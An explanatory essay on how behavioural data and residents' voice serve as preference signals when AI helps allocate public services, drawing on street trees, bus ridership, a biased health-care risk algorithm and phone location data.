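# Behaviour or Voice as the Preference Signal for AI-Run Public Services

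## Signals, preferences and the allocation of public services

Public bodies allocate scarce resources such as hours of bus service, road repairs, housing vouchers and street trees. To do this well, they need to know roughly what residents want, and more and more of them use AI to help infer this from data. A *preference signal* is any data from which a system infers what residents want. Some signals are by-products of behaviour, such as the number of people who board a bus. Others are *voice*, which is what residents deliberately tell a public body through complaints, surveys, votes or deliberation. Relying on behaviour rather than voice can direct services to different streets and different people, so the choice of signal partly determines who is served.

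Chicago's street trees are a simple example that does not depend on AI. Residents request a tree through 311, the city's line for non-emergency services, and staff handle all requests in the order they arrive, according to the City of Chicago's *Tree Planting*. The *Chicago Urban Forest Management Plan* (2023) lists requests from residents and aldermen first among the drivers of the city's street tree management. From 2011 to 2021, North Lawndale on the West Side received an average of 4.1 new trees per street mile, a seventh of the rate in Edgewater on the North Side, according to Windy City Word's *Chicago planted 18,000 trees this year*. Trees shade 10.7% of North Lawndale's land, compared with 16% across the city.

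Maybe people in North Lawndale just wanted fewer trees. A Chicago Tribune story, *Chicago says it's on track to plant 15,000 trees* (2022), gives some reason to doubt it. Dulce Garduno, a volunteer who knocked on doors in nearby Little Village, had submitted more than 300 requests, and estimated that 90% of the residents she spoke to agreed to one. This is one volunteer's estimate from a different neighbourhood, and saying yes on your own doorstep is easier than finding the right form. Still, it doesn't look like indifference to trees. (Nor does the queue have to explain the whole gap. Another organiser pointed out that some areas with few trees also have fewer grass strips to plant them in.)

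The alternative is to plant where heat is worst or shade is thinnest, regardless of who asks. Streetsblog NYC's *Arboricide! City Quietly Axes Street Tree Requests* (2025) reports that New York has moved towards this by ending residents' requests and planting by zone. Chicago still takes requests but gives priority to those from trained volunteers, and in the first year of its new programme a third of the 18,000 trees went to 11 priority neighbourhoods. This second kind of rule follows *need*, meaning how badly a person lacks something by an agreed standard, whether or not they ask for it or use it. It also has a weakness, which is that people who never wanted a tree may not water it. A young tree needs steady watering for its first three summers, and Chicago asks residents, in a notice left on the doorknob, to water it every week.

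### The allocation loop

Any system that allocates a service from a signal goes round the same loop. With trees it runs like this:

1. The city collects a signal. A resident files a request, and 311 logs it.
2. The city infers something from the request, namely that someone at this address wants a tree. It also tends to infer, usually without anyone noticing, that the addresses with no request don't want one.
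3. The city combines many people's signals through an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. First come, first served is an aggregation rule. It ranks requests by date and takes no account of how hot the street is.
4. The city allocates. A crew plants a tree at one address and therefore not at another.
5. The city observes the result, which feeds into the signal for the next round.

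Errors can build up at the fifth step. Chicago's programme spent part of its first year clearing a three-year backlog of 311 requests. People who wait that long may well stop asking, and the records would then show less demand on the blocks where the city had been slowest. Officials also adapt, for instance in Beijing, where the city ranks local administrators on how they handle hotline complaints.

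Software can take over any one of these steps and leave the rest to people, so "AI allocates the service" is vague until someone specifies which step.

### Five signals

| Signal | Who produces it | Cost to them | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Everyone who uses the service | Nothing beyond the use itself | What people did, given what was on offer |
| Complaints and requests | Residents who notice a problem and know whom to tell | A few minutes and some know-how | One problem or wish, usually at one place |
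| Surveys | People whom the public body contacts and who answer | Minutes | Whatever the public body chose to ask |
| Votes | Eligible residents who turn out | Time to learn the options and cast a ballot | A choice from a fixed list |
| Deliberation | A small group, often a random sample | Hours or days | What to do, and the reasons for it |

A *revealed preference* is one that economists infer from what a person chose or used. A *stated preference* is one that a person reports in a survey, instruction or interview. Usage records are evidence of revealed preferences and surveys of stated ones. Complaints have features of both, because a complaint is a statement but filing it is also an act that takes time and effort. A model trained on complaint logs will therefore reflect who files complaints as well as what is broken.

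Residents produce usage data with no extra effort, so it can cover a great many people, but only those the service already reaches. Deliberation can take a whole weekend, so few people will do it. Those who do can explain what they think and change their minds, which boarding records don't show.

### Facts, wants and judgements of value

A signal may be about a fact (there is a pothole on this street), a want (I would use a bus if one ran here) or a value judgement (families with small children should come first). Each needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from using a signal about one to settle another.

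One report can be enough to establish a fact, because somebody can go and check. Twenty reports of the same pothole suggest that the street is busy or that its residents often report problems, not that the pothole is worse. For some facts, a public body does better not to wait for residents at all. Trees need trimming whether or not anyone calls, and residents' calls are a patchy guide to which ones need it. In April 2023 Chicago stopped trimming trees on request and moved to a schedule that covers every block in turn, a change that the City of Chicago (2025) presents as part of the same push for equity as its tree planting.

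Each person is the best authority on what they want, and it matters how many people want the same thing. Usage can be decent evidence of a want when the service exists and people can reach it, but boarding counts can't measure demand for a bus that doesn't run.

Judgements of value concern how one person's claim compares with another's, and neither boardings nor a temperature map can settle them. A map can show that one street is hotter than the next, but somebody has to judge whether hotter streets should come before residents who have waited longer. First come, first served also rests on a value judgement, that asking early carries moral weight, although people tend to treat it as the neutral default. When a Chicago resident requests a tree, the city learns that the resident wants one and that there may be room for it, a fact forestry staff then check on site. The resident has said nothing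 about going ahead of North Lawndale, and the city adds that priority by serving requests in order.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how people respond when a service gets worse. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. Exit is easy for people who have somewhere else to go, but managers see only falling sales or membership, not why people left. Complaints explain what is wrong, but they take effort and work only if somebody in charge has a reason to listen. Loyalty, his third term, makes people less likely to leave and so gives voice more time to work.

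Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railway performed badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. He argued that the competition made the railway worse, contrary to the usual economic view that competition forces improvement. The railway could fall back on public money, so losing revenue put little pressure on it, and the customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have made the most trouble had they stayed. He saw the same pattern in state schools, where the parents who care most about quality are among the first to switch to private schools.

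Systems that learn from records can be misled when people stop using a service. Suppose a bus route becomes unreliable. The riders with cars leave first, so boardings fall. If those riders were also the ones who used to write in, complaints fall as well. A system that uses boardings to measure demand will recommend less service, and one that uses complaints to measure problems will report that the route has improved. Combining the two signals would not fix this, because the same departures have distorted both.

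People don't always choose to leave a service, either. Chu and Rouault (2026) write in *Between Hype and Reality* that more people than ever are dropping out of critical public services while still eligible, because they missed an administrative step. A missed form and a considered decision to leave can look identical in enrolment data. Only the considered decision, which is what Hirschman means by exit, is evidence of what the person wanted.

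Some services offer hardly any exit to observe. A street tree's shade is close to a *public good*, which one person can enjoy without using it up and from which others are hard to exclude. People don't tap a card to stand in the shade, and they can leave a treeless street only by moving house. A city that wants to know whether people value the shade has to ask them or find indirect evidence in their behaviour.

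### What AI does in public services in late 2026

Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) notes that New York is one of a few cities that publish which algorithms their agencies use. Its records therefore offer an unusually clear view, though only of one city. The latest list, the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), shows 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 at 11 agencies in 2022. It includes only tools that analyse data with machine learning or similar methods, make or assist decisions, and materially affect the public.

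The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, as City & State (2026) noted in covering a state audit, so part of the rise in the count may reflect better reporting. Thirty-nine agencies took part and listed nothing, including the parks department, which plants the trees. Some of the 86 are trivial, such as automatic captions in Zoom meetings and the one-off use of a chatbot to draw an app icon.

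The column on autonomy is more useful and has four levels. With an *informative* tool, employees use or ignore the output as they like. A *supervised* tool can act only with an employee's explicit permission. A *monitored* tool acts unless an employee overrides it, and a *fully autonomous* tool acts with no employee involved. The child welfare agency and the Department of Correction together list six tools for allocating resources. Four are informative and two are supervised, so by the city's own account, an employee decides whether each of the six has any effect.

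A tool labelled "fully autonomous", however, can have a limited role. FloodVision, which has that label, detects flooding in road-camera footage and estimates its depth. It establishes a fact without any resident doing or saying anything, and the environmental agency treats the result as one of several data points.

One of the six shows how a behavioural signal enters a decision about scarce help. The city has set aside 100 housing vouchers for families who receive preventive services from the child welfare agency. A model uses records of past investigations and time in foster care to estimate how likely a family is to apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within 12 months. It then ranks the open cases. A service provider meets the family to assess its housing needs and offers vouchers based on that meeting. The ranking is one of several ways the agency finds families to consider.

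The model predicts an act, applying for shelter, and doesn't award vouchers. That act is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters, which here is the risk of homelessness. Families of the kind that would sleep on a relative's floor rather than apply would presumably rank low, however bad their housing.

Ranking can also have more influence than the word "informative" suggests. The same agency has staff to review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 child protection investigations a year, and it selects those with the highest predicted likelihood of severe harm. Its reviewers never see the scores, and the tool plays no part in deciding what services a family gets, but a case's rank largely determines whether it is among the 6% reviewed.

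New York also applies AI to voice. The Department of City Planning's Voice to Vision tool uses language models to tag residents' comments from neighbourhood planning sessions by theme and location, and to draft summaries that cite the original comments. Staff review all of this output before publication, and planners decide what to build.

South Korea plans to do both things nationally. On 25 August 2026 its interior ministry presented the cabinet with a strategy for what it calls the world's best "AI democratic government", which Park (박, 2026) describes in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*. Citizens now have to find the services they need and apply for them. The ministry wants government to identify what each person needs and tell them about it before they ask. From 2027 a single "AI national secretary" is to offer services that fit individual circumstances, which requires personal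 data. Round-the-clock AI advice will cover welfare, safety, tax, agriculture, and food and drugs.

The voice half of the strategy is a platform whose name means roughly "Everyone's Square". AI will classify and summarise citizens' policy proposals, compare them with similar existing policies, and help develop them into policies or projects. Citizens will be able to debate on the platform as well as make proposals, according to Choi (최, 2026) in *국민주권, AI로 구현… 행안부, 'AI 민주정부' 실현 본격화*. Interior minister Yun Ho-jung described the strategy's core as popular sovereignty rather than the adoption of technology, according to Kim (김, 2026) in *'메가 프로젝트' '모두의 AI' 이어 'AI 민주정부'도 등장, 이재명 정부의 끝없는 AI 드라이브*.

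These are plans, and every function Park describes involves advising, notifying, sorting, comparing or drafting. None of them has software grant a benefit or adopt a proposal. But sorting is still a substantial power, because condensing a thousand proposals about buses into one paragraph means deciding which of them count as the same proposal and which details to drop. That is already the third step of the loop. New York's planners can trace a summary back to the comments behind it. The Korean accounts describe no equivalent for the platform, although the ministry plans an ethics standard and an impact assessment for public-sector AI.

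## Inferring preferences from what people use

Economists have studied how to infer preferences from behaviour since at least 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed the idea of revealed preference. If a consumer buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson wanted to base the theory of demand on people's choices because, unlike their satisfaction, these can be observed. His main requirement was that choices be consistent. For example, someone who takes the bus when a bicycle is available shouldn't take the bicycle on another day when the options are the same.

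Real commuters often make different choices on different days, since they may have a heavy bag one day and want some exercise the next. Later models therefore predict the probability of each choice.

### The choice formula

The usual model is logit, which Train (2010), in *Logit*, describes as by far the easiest and most widely used model of choice between separate options. The probability that a person picks option j is:

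`P(j) = exp(V_j) / sum over k of exp(V_k)`

V_j is the part of option j's value that the analyst can account for, and the sum covers every option the person had, including j. The formula assumes that each option's full value is V plus a random term for everything the analyst can't see, such as the heavy bag, and that people pick the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and have an extreme value distribution, the formula follows exactly.

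The analyst uses data on the option each person chose, the options they passed up, and each option's features, such as duration and fare. The analyst then estimates how much weight people give each feature by finding the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose the estimated weights are −0.04 per minute and −0.2 per dollar. A 40-minute bus ride costing $2 then has a V of −2, and so does a 25-minute drive costing $5, so each has a 50% probability of being chosen. Cutting ten minutes from the bus ride raises its V to −1.6 and its probability to 60%. The weights also imply that a minute is worth 20 cents to this commuter, or $12 an hour.

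Only differences in V affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every option's V leaves them unchanged. The model can therefore show that a commuter prefers the bus to the car, but not that the bus matters more to her than to her neighbour. Analysts often convert values into money to make such comparisons, but poorer riders will usually pay less to save ten minutes, so this makes their time look less valuable.

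The formula also mispredicts when two options are near-copies. If the city adds a second bus identical to the first, all three options have a V of −2, and the predicted share of bus trips rises from a half to two thirds, although nobody has gained anything. More elaborate versions group similar options to avoid this.

The economist Daniel McFadden developed the method after facing the problem of how to analyse freeway placement, then tested it on BART, the rail system under construction around San Francisco. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, once BART was running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's model predicted that 6.3% of travellers would use it, and 6.2% did, according to the economist David Henderson.

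The forecast's accuracy is impressive, since BART wasn't yet an option when travellers made the choices it was based on. Such a forecast was possible because a new train is partly a new combination of things people already trade off, such as time and money. If a train has a quality that no existing option has, past choices don't show how much weight people would give it. According to an editor's comment in ACCESS Magazine (2016), few later forecasts for other American rail systems came close, even though anyone could use McFadden's models.

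Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of AI methods for inferring goals from actions, has the same structure and applies it to sequences of actions, such as the turns a taxi driver makes between two addresses. In one common version, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(R), where R is the route's total reward, and software searches for the rewards that make the observed routes most likely. These methods also have the same weakness. A driver who never uses a certain bridge may dislike the toll or not know the bridge is there, and the routes alone don't show which.

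### What has to be true for this to work

Reading a preference from a choice depends on several assumptions:

- The analyst knows what the options were. A boarding record shows the bus someone took and none of the alternatives, so the analyst has to reconstruct those from timetables, maps and guesses about who owns a car.
- The person knew about the options too. Someone who has never heard of the express bus hasn't rejected it.
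- There were real alternatives. With only one option, the formula reduces to exp(V) / exp(V), which is 1 whatever V is. A rider with no other way to get to work will keep boarding whether the bus is good or terrible, and the boardings reveal nothing about how much she likes it.
- Wants are reasonably stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a smoker who flushes his cigarettes down the toilet and buys a new pack the next day. It isn't obvious which of these choices a public body should respect.
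- The choice doesn't affect anyone else. A commuter who drives takes account of her own journey time but not of the delay to the bus behind her, so a record of her choice leaves out part of what it costs.

### Journeys to a park and moves between towns

Many public services have no price, so economists look at what people give up to use them. A park may be free to enter, but visitors still have to travel there, and the *travel-cost method* treats the cost of the journey as if it were the price of a ticket.

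Suppose three towns of 1,000 people lie at different distances from a park. The cost of a round trip includes fares or fuel and the value of the travel time.

| Cost of a round trip | Visits a year | Value to visitors above the cost of the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra 2 in cost goes with 200 fewer visits. The analyst infers that an entry fee of 2 would cut the nearest town's visits to 200, the same as the middle town's, and that a fee of 4 would end them. The nearest town's keenest visitors must therefore value a visit at about 4 more than it costs them, and its least keen at about what it costs them. That averages 2 over 400 visits, or 800 a year. The same reasoning gives a value of 200 a year for the middle town, so the park is worth 1,000 a year to its visitors beyond what they spend getting there. A city could compare that with the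 cost of upkeep.

The method counts only visits, so someone who never goes but is glad the park exists adds nothing to the total. It also relies on people in the three towns having similar tastes. People who love parks may have moved to the nearest town to be near the park, and part of the drop in visits with distance would then reflect taste rather than the cost of travel.

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout argued that people shop for public services by choosing where to live. A family that wants good schools picks a town that spends on them, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course. Tiebout treated the decision to move or stay as evidence of what people want, like a purchase in a market.

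In one of his examples, lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages, so taxes go up in towns with beaches. Residents who don't care much about the beach now have a reason to move to a town without one. If enough of them move, the country employs fewer lifeguards without any resident having filled in a survey or written to the mayor, much as it would buy less of anything that became more expensive.

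For this to work cleanly, Tiebout had to assume that people can move freely, know what every town taxes and provides, and have many towns to choose from. He also assumed that they live on dividends, so jobs don't tie them down, and that no town's services affect its neighbours. Finally, he assumed that each town has a population at which its services are cheapest per head, and that towns try to grow or shrink towards it.

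He knew that people don't live like this. He called the expense of moving a cost of registering demand, and the higher it is, the worse the outcome. He was more optimistic about people's knowledge, citing a few studies that found surprising awareness of local taxes and services, but this was still disputed decades later. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) reports that areas with many separate municipalities seemed to supply public goods more efficiently than consolidated ones, but many citizens knew so little about local services that critics doubted their choices could be the reason.

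Using moves as a signal has two further problems. A house comes with a bundle of things, so a family that moves for the schools also appears to have chosen the beach. And some people couldn't buy a house in some towns at all. Tiebout mentions Levittown, outside New York, as a town seeking residents, but its developer refused to sell to Black families, so their absence was no evidence of what they thought of its services.

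### Why a street lamp defeats the method

Tiebout was replying to Samuelson, who had argued in 1954 that no market could determine the right amount of a public good. Tiebout accepted this for national spending, such as defence, which people can't change by moving to another town. Samuelson's argument applies equally to public goods shared within a single street.

Suppose a street lamp costs 60, and the three residents of a dark street value it at 40, 30 and 20. None will buy it alone, because even the resident who values it most would be paying 60 for something worth 40 to her. Together they value it at 90, so they would be better off with the lamp. An analyst looking at purchases would see that nobody bought one and conclude that nobody wanted it enough.

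The values people place on a public good have to be added up because everyone enjoys the same unit. People who buy bread all face one price and choose how much to buy, whereas people on a street all get the same amount of light but value it differently. Under Samuelson's condition, the amount of a public good is right when individual marginal values, meaning what each person would give for a little more, add up to the marginal cost of providing it. If a second lamp would be worth 15, 10 and 5 to the three residents, the total is 30, and the street should stop at one lamp if a second would cost more than that.

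Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided the taxes funding the good don't distort what people do. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, points out that Samuelson wasn't the first to add values up this way. Samuelson's contribution was an explicit ethical judgement about how well off each person should be. Many allocations are efficient, and identifying the best one requires such a judgement.

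Once the lamp is up, residents' behaviour still doesn't show how much they value it. All three get the same light whether they value it at 40 or at 20, and none of them can choose to have less. A city could count how many more people walk down the street after dark, which would be some evidence, but the count would miss a resident who stays in and feels safer.

The city could also ask. But suppose it charges each resident in proportion to the value they report. If all three are honest, the keenest pays about 27. If she reports 15 instead of 40, the reports still add up to 65, the city still installs the lamp, and she pays about 14. This is *free riding*, enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. The resident who values the lamp at 30 has the same temptation. If he reports 10 while she reports 15, the total falls to 45 and they all stay in the dark. (Some payment rules make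 honesty the best policy, but they can be expensive.)

In practice, people free ride less than the theory predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical experiment in which ten students get €10 each and secretly put as much as they like into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each ends up with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything gets €28. A purely selfish player would give nothing. In such experiments, players usually contribute between 40% and 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. Contributions fall when the game is repeated, though never to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face.

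These results weaken the claim that people always hide what they want, but they don't show that contributions measure value. In the basic game, every student has the same money at stake, yet some give everything and others nothing. Someone who inferred the students' valuations from their contributions would conclude that they valued the pot very differently, when the contributions reflect things like fairness and trust.

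Few public services are as pure a public good as a street lamp. The economist Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that highways, hospitals and libraries all get worse when more people use them, and Samuelson agreed that most of what governments do is a blend of public and private goods. A bus seat is close to a private good, because two people can't sit in it at once, and boardings are decent evidence of the demand for seats. The quieter roads and cleaner air that come from having fewer cars are closer to public goods. People who never board the bus enjoy them too, so a planner who goes by boardings alone will leave these benefits out.

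Samuelson remarked that planners have no "omniscient calculating machine" to find the best allocation. Even with one, they would still need to know what residents value, and residents can have a reason not to tell them.

### What choices leave out about fairness

Free riding concerns how much people want a service for themselves. People may also have views about who else should get it, and choice data are even less informative about those views. In *What is the general Welfare?*, the economist Manski (2025) gives a short proof of this.

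He supposes that a person cares both about how good her own choice is for her and about how options and choices are distributed across the population. He also assumes that her choice is too small to change the distribution and that, whatever the distribution is, she prefers a better outcome for herself to a worse one. She will therefore choose whatever is best for her, regardless of her views on distribution.

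A resident may believe strongly that poorer districts should get buses first. She will still catch the bus at the end of her street, because walking to work wouldn't send that bus to a poorer district. Her neighbour, who doesn't care about poorer districts, catches the same bus. Their travel records look identical, though the two might draw quite different route maps if each ran the transport department.

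Manski acknowledges that the proof has limits. People make small donations to large charities, which is hard to reconcile with the proof. But both assumptions seem realistic for something like catching a bus.

His model also shows how much the missing information can matter. Suppose a city can afford to offer a new service to at most 30% of residents, chosen at random, and each would gain 1 unit from it. If residents don't care about equality, the city should offer it to the full 30%, for an average gain of 0.3. If they dislike unequal access, Manski subtracts a loss equal to a weight times the share who get the offer times the share who don't. With a weight of 2, the loss is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, which is more than the gain, so the city does best to offer the service to nobody. Everyone who got an offer would accept it in both cases, so the city couldn't learn from take-up data which case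 it was in.

Manski doesn't expect much progress from studying actual choices, which he thinks are hard to interpret even when people care only about themselves. He puts more hope in *stated-choice* studies, in which researchers describe hypothetical situations and ask people what they would choose. These situations, he writes, "are not limited by what nature offers". A city could ask residents whether they would accept waiting five minutes longer so that a district without a bus could have one, even if it had never offered anyone that trade. McFadden's model, by contrast, could forecast use of a train that didn't exist yet, but only from trade-offs that travellers were already making.

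People don't always do what they say they would, and their answers depend a lot on how the question is worded. Manski distinguishes stated-choice studies from surveys that ask whether a tax is "fair" without defining the word. He also suggests letting people give the probability that they would choose each option, since no description of a hypothetical situation is complete. Health economists have used stated-choice experiments to study how much people value different kinds of equality in health. For most policies, nobody has this information yet. Until they do, Manski recommends working out the best policy under several assumptions about what people want.

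## What usage records leave out

Boarding records count only people who got on a bus. They leave out people who were passed by a full bus, people who gave up on the route, and people whose street never had a bus. This unrecorded demand, from people for whom the service was full, absent or out of reach, is called *censored demand*. Gammelli and Rodrigues (2020), in *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*, point out that observed demand can never exceed supply. A model trained on past trips therefore reflects both what people wanted and what the operator provided.

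Suppose a city runs buses in two districts:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips people want each day | 400 | 250 |
| Seats | 100 | 300 |
| Recorded trips | 100 | 250 |
| Trips unserved | 300 | 0 |
| Empty seats | 0 | 50 |
| Share of 100 new seats, in proportion to recorded trips | 29 | 71 |

The city buys 100 more seats and divides them by recorded trips. About 71 go to B, which already has 50 empty seats, and 29 go to A, where people want to make 300 more trips than the buses can carry. If the city repeats this every year, A's recorded trips and its share of new seats slowly rise, but the buses don't meet A's demand until the seventh year. By then the city has bought 700 seats when 300 would have been enough, and B has about 691 seats for 250 trips.

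A planner who checked how full the buses were would do much better, because A's are packed and B's aren't. But a full bus shows only that demand is at least 100, so the record is the same whether demand is 101 or 400.

Cutting a little-used service can also make it look less wanted. Suppose 100 commuters an hour face the earlier choice between a 40-minute bus ride and a 25-minute drive, and so split evenly. The bus comes every 20 minutes, so the 40 minutes include an average wait of 10. If the city halves the service, the average wait rises to 20 minutes and ridership falls from 50 to 40 an hour. Halving it again raises the wait to 40 minutes and reduces ridership to 23.

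If the city judges the route by total boardings, each fall seems to justify the previous cut. But boardings per bus rise from about 17 to 27 to 31, because service shrinks faster than use. Whether the cuts continue therefore depends a lot on which number the city tracks. Neither number shows what happened to people who could no longer get to work.

### An algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness

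Medical spending has the same problem as bus boardings. It reflects both how ill people are and how easily they can get care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example of the harm this can do. It examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

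The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. For each patient they had the algorithm's risk score, the data behind it, and the patient's later health and spending. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

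Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending for the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of spending had to understate how ill Black patients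 were.

All of these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that some Black patients trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, they trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only what each one predicted. They then compared the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

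| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The new target nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients but was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme's purpose is to save money. Choosing the right target from the table therefore requires first deciding what the programme is for.

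The paper's most quoted figure, a rise in the proportion of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation and not from any of the new models. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The figure therefore measures the size of the gap.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% there would have been if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. This is some reason to doubt that a public body can make a poor proxy safe by having an employee review its output.

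### What has happened since 2019

The developer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with spending, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

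New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, telling it to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, 2019). UnitedHealth welcomed the finding that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost" and said that the score was only one of many things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The model does predict cost, but that doesn't answer the criticism. The claim about doctors' knowledge is hard to reconcile with how little the doctors in the study changed the selection.

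In 2024 the US health department, HHS, issued a rule against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", both automated and non-automated (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*). Health providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that a reorganisation at HHS and the removal of guidance had left enforcement unclear. A court later struck down the wider rule's provisions on gender identity. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the other provisions, including the one on decision tools, remain in force.

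In July 2026, however, HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI, an older civil rights law. Disparate impact means an unequal effect on different groups, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still treat statistical gaps as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. The announcement doesn't mention algorithms, but an algorithm that ignores race and predicts spending accurately for everyone would be hard to challenge as intentional discrimination.

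Researchers still use the case to test methods, helped by synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team released. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the original score into a prediction of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 too low for a group of mostly sicker patients who made up a third of the records, and too high for everyone else. About half of the Black patients' records and a third of the White patients' were in that group, and even within it the score understated Black patients' illness more than White patients'. A model they trained to predict spending also overstated women's illness relative to men's, which a check on race alone would miss.

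Predicting spending is sometimes reasonable. The model in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) predicts one-year costs because Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, needs to adjust payments for how expensive patients are likely to be. Even for this purpose, past spending may be a poor guide to what Medicare ought to pay. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) tests formulas that make payments for minority groups match "fair spending targets" instead of just following past costs, though someone still has to decide what counts as fair.

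### Who is missing from phone data

Some people use a service but don't appear in the data about it. Phone location data is an important example because public bodies use it to estimate where people go. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several American cities used visit counts from SafeGraph, a company with data from about 47 million devices whose owners had let an app track them.

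Such data is hard to check because there is rarely an independent count of who visited a place. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) realised that polling places are an exception. Officials record how many people vote at each one, and voter files give their ages and races, although vendors sometimes have to estimate race.

The researchers matched 539,607 voters in North Carolina's 2018 election to 558 polling places. For each place, they took the number of devices on election day and subtracted the average for the days before and after, to remove people who were there for other reasons. They divided the result by the number of voters to get the place's *coverage*.

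SafeGraph's coverage of voters was lower at polling places where more voters were over 65 or non-white. The correlations were weak, at −0.14 for age and −0.11 for race, but both were more negative than on any of the 40 ordinary weekdays checked. Even so, if officials had distributed masks in proportion to SafeGraph's counts, the polling places with the oldest and least white voters would have received 13% of the masks, despite having 21% of the voters.

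The data were also noisy in general. Places where SafeGraph detected 20 extra devices had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters.

Phone ownership probably explains part of the age gap. In 2019, 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 had a smartphone, compared with 53% of those over 65. Ownership hardly differed by race, so the racial gap may have more to do with which apps people use, whether they allow tracking, or how good the signal is where they live. The audit can't distinguish these explanations. Its results describe places, so they don't show how likely an individual older or non-white person is to be in the data.

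SafeGraph had checked the data itself and found it "well-sampled across demographic categories". It guessed each device's home neighbourhood and assumed that device owners had the same racial mix as their neighbourhood. It also checked race and age separately, and only at national level. Non-white Americans are younger on average, and younger people are better covered, so a check on race alone will understate the racial gap in coverage. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the sample of 47 million devices was already large enough but unrepresentative.

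### People who stop wanting what they can't get

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get, usually without noticing. If a public body cares only about satisfying people's wants, keeping the fox from the grapes does no harm by that standard, because the fox no longer wants them. Elster thought this was a serious problem for judging policies by whether they satisfy people's wants.

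A woman who grew up in District A and only looked for jobs within walking distance would not be waiting at the bus stop, so even a perfect count of passengers left behind would miss her. If a surveyor asked whether she needed a bus, she might honestly say no.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related argument about poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time may come to accept it and take pleasure in small comforts, so their reported satisfaction is a bad guide to how they are doing. One of his examples is a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, though nobody thought the widows were that much healthier. Sen concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy or travel to work.

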